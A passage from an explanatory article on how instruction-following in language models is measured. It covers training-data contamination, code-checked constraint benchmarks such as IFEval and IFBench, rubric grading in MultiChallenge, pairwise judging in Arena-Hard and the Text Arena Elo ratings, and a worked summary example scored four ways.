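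To test this process, NVIDIA generated over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks and mixed them with unrelated examples. The process detected 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, with one false positive. In the real post-training data, it removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total, but these matched 6% of all test questions and affected 22 of the 30 benchmarks that NVIDIA checked.

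For Super-NI, this kind of check could miss the most important problem, which is a model training on thousands of other instances of a test task. Every instance of a task has the same definition, so a program that removes recurring text would remove the definition and compare only the inputs. Searching for the definitions would catch such training, unless someone had reworded them, as often happens when developers add new templates. Some inputs are also too short for the method, since a word analogy may have fewer than eight words.

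### When the training data is secret

The developers of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma have not published their full training data. The SkillSmith researchers kept their ten test tasks out of their own training, but Gemma's earlier training data may have included them.

If a model may have been trained on these tasks, a high score is still evidence that it can do them, but it doesn't show whether the model succeeded by following the instructions or because of that training. A low score is easier to interpret, because training on the tasks would normally have raised it.

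Comparisons between methods are more reliable if all the methods start from the same model, since any leakage gives them the same advantage. But leakage can still hide real differences by bringing every method's score close to the maximum. In the SkillSmith experiments, the three best methods won about half their comparisons with each other after training on the target tasks. The researchers attribute this to the tasks being easy and having plenty of training data, but earlier exposure to the tasks would have the same effect.

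### What model reports use instead

NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from March 2026 with 120 billion parameters, doesn't include a Super-NI score. A few datasets from the older collections remain, such as HellaSwag and Winogrande, but NVIDIA uses them to test the model before instruction tuning. For the finished model, it reports three tests of chat and instruction following, along with scores for two models of similar size:

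| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 72.6 | 73.8 | 68.3 |
| MultiChallenge | 55.2 | 61.5 | 58.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 90.3 |

GPT-OSS-120B comes last on IFBench and first on Arena-Hard by 15 points, so the tests clearly don't measure a single ability.

They aren't fully independent of the training either. Nemotron's reinforcement learning included what NVIDIA calls a "multi-challenge dataset" of complex instructions with fixed grading criteria. NVIDIA also trained its reward model partly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers. Arena-Hard's prompts come from the same site. The test items may all be new to the model, but it has trained on similar kinds of requests, much as Tk-Instruct had trained on Super-NI's format.

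### Constraints checked by code

IFEval, which Google researchers released in 2023, has about 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It uses only 25 kinds of constraint, and developers soon began training models on similar ones. IFBench (2025) therefore uses 58 new kinds in 300 prompts.

An answer that meets two of three constraints gets 67% if the score is the share of constraints met, but zero if an answer has to meet them all. A strict score uses the answer as written, while a loose one also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes formatting or an opening or closing line. NVIDIA reports 70.9 for Nemotron 3.5 Super, using the strict share of constraints met. It labels Nemotron 3 Super's older score of 72.6 "prompt", which probably means that an answer had to meet every constraint, so the lower new score may not show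 a decline.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, measured 72.3 for the same model, while NVIDIA reported 70.9 using the same scoring rule. A difference of about a point between published scores may therefore come from the test settings. After Mehta and Chen trained the model by reinforcement learning on requests with many constraints, its score rose to 76.8.

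Part of the gain may come from the model learning to avoid formatting that the checker rejects. The checker had rejected some of the original model's answers because of list numbers or bold text, and after training, the share of answers with unrequested bold fell from 17.1% to 5.8%. Training made the model worse at one constraint, which requires each line to be indented further than the last. The trained model more often put the lines in a code block, where the unindented marks around the block broke the pattern, and the success rate fell from 56.9% to 33.3%.

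The main weakness of this design is that it ignores content, so a summary with the right number of words passes even if every fact in it is wrong.

### Criteria graded by a model

Another approach is to write a list of criteria for each request and have a language model decide whether an answer meets them. The criteria can cover things a program can't check, such as whether a plan accounts for an injury.

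MultiChallenge, which Scale AI published in 2025, tests language models on multi-turn conversations. For each conversation, a person has written a yes-or-no question about what the final answer must get right, and a language model grades the answer by responding to that question. The test covers four abilities: following an instruction from an earlier turn, using facts the user mentioned earlier, editing the right version of a text, and staying consistent.

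In one conversation, a user mentions having high blood pressure and wanting to lose weight, then later asks for a weekly exercise plan to share with a partner who has asthma and wants to build muscle. In all eight attempts, Nemotron 3.5 Super planned for the partner's goal but not for the user's weight loss. After Mehta and Chen's training, it passed in five of eight attempts. Its overall MultiChallenge score rose from 58.3 to 66.6, even though all the training requests were single messages.

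Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training data, so they had an interest in a good result. But other groups built MultiChallenge and IFBench, and the gains on both are larger than chance would explain.

These scores depend on the criteria and the grader. Mehta and Chen also tested a version of the model trained on documents, using GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark in which an answer has to meet every criterion, so a single faulty one can make a request impossible to pass. Other models audited the criteria and flagged 49 as broken and 27 as needing clearer instructions. Correcting them raised the trained model's score from 24.2% to 31.0% and the original model's from 10.4% to 12.4%. An answer also gets no credit for useful information that the criteria's writer didn't think of.

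### Comparing two answers

Arena-Hard takes difficult requests from Chatbot Arena. A language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is based on how often the tested model wins. WildBench, from 2024, uses 1,024 requests from the WildChat logs. Its judge compares answers using a checklist for each request. It can also count a narrow win as a tie when the winning answer is much longer.

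This design suits advice, stories and other open-ended requests because no one has to write a correct answer in advance. But judges can favor long or well-formatted answers, as earlier AlpacaEval results showed, and may also favor whichever answer comes first. The meaning of a score also depends on the baseline. Scoring 74% against a weak model could be less impressive than scoring 52% against a strong one.

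For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA built its own comparison test with 3,713 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each pair of answers in both orders, and NVIDIA adjusts the result for length. Nemotron won 52.7% of the time. The opposing answers come from earlier comparisons judged by people, so this figure can't be compared with an Arena-Hard score.

Human judges don't remove the problem of style. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives Elo ratings based on people's votes on the Text Arena leaderboard, with and without statistical adjustments:

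| Adjustment | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1413 ± 12 | 1445 ± 7 |
| Style | 1420 ± 12 | 1426 ± 7 |
| Factuality | 1441 ± 20 | 1386 ± 12 |

Ultra, a much larger model, leads Super by 32 points before any adjustment. Adjusting for style nearly eliminates that lead, and adjusting for factuality puts Super ahead by 55 points. Super's ratings are preliminary, but which model people "prefer" evidently depends on what the analysis adjusts for.

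### One summary scored four ways

Suppose a user wants a notice summarized in at most 20 words, without the word "closed". According to the notice, Mill Road bridge will be closed to cars from 3 to 14 June while engineers replace its supports. Pedestrians and cyclists can still cross, and drivers should use Station Street.

The stored reference is "Mill Road bridge is shut to cars from 3 to 14 June, but pedestrians and cyclists can cross." Three models answer as follows:

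- **A:** "Mill Road bridge is shut to cars from 3 to 14 July, but pedestrians and cyclists can cross."
- **B:** "Drivers cannot use Mill Road bridge between 3 and 14 June; people on foot or bikes still can."
- **C:** "The Mill Road bridge will be closed to cars from 3 to 14 June while engineers replace its supports. You can still walk or cycle across, and drivers should take Station Street instead."

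The three criteria are that the summary says the bridge is closed to cars, gives the right dates, and mentions that people can still walk or cycle across. The last column is an estimate of what a careful judge would probably do.

| Answer | ROUGE-L | Constraints met | Criteria met | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | Loses to B and probably to C |
| B | 38.9 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Beats A; uncertain against C |
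| C | 43.1 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Probably beats A; uncertain against B |

A gets by far the highest ROUGE-L score because it copies the reference's wording, although it would send drivers to the bridge in the wrong month. A and B get the same result from the constraint checker. Under the criteria, A loses marks for the wrong month, but C gets full marks because nobody included the word limit. In a comparison, C might beat B because it is more helpful, or lose because it ignored both of the user's restrictions.

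B is the best answer to this request but has the lowest ROUGE-L score. Many of the summaries in the 15-task slice could therefore be good despite their average score of 22.1.
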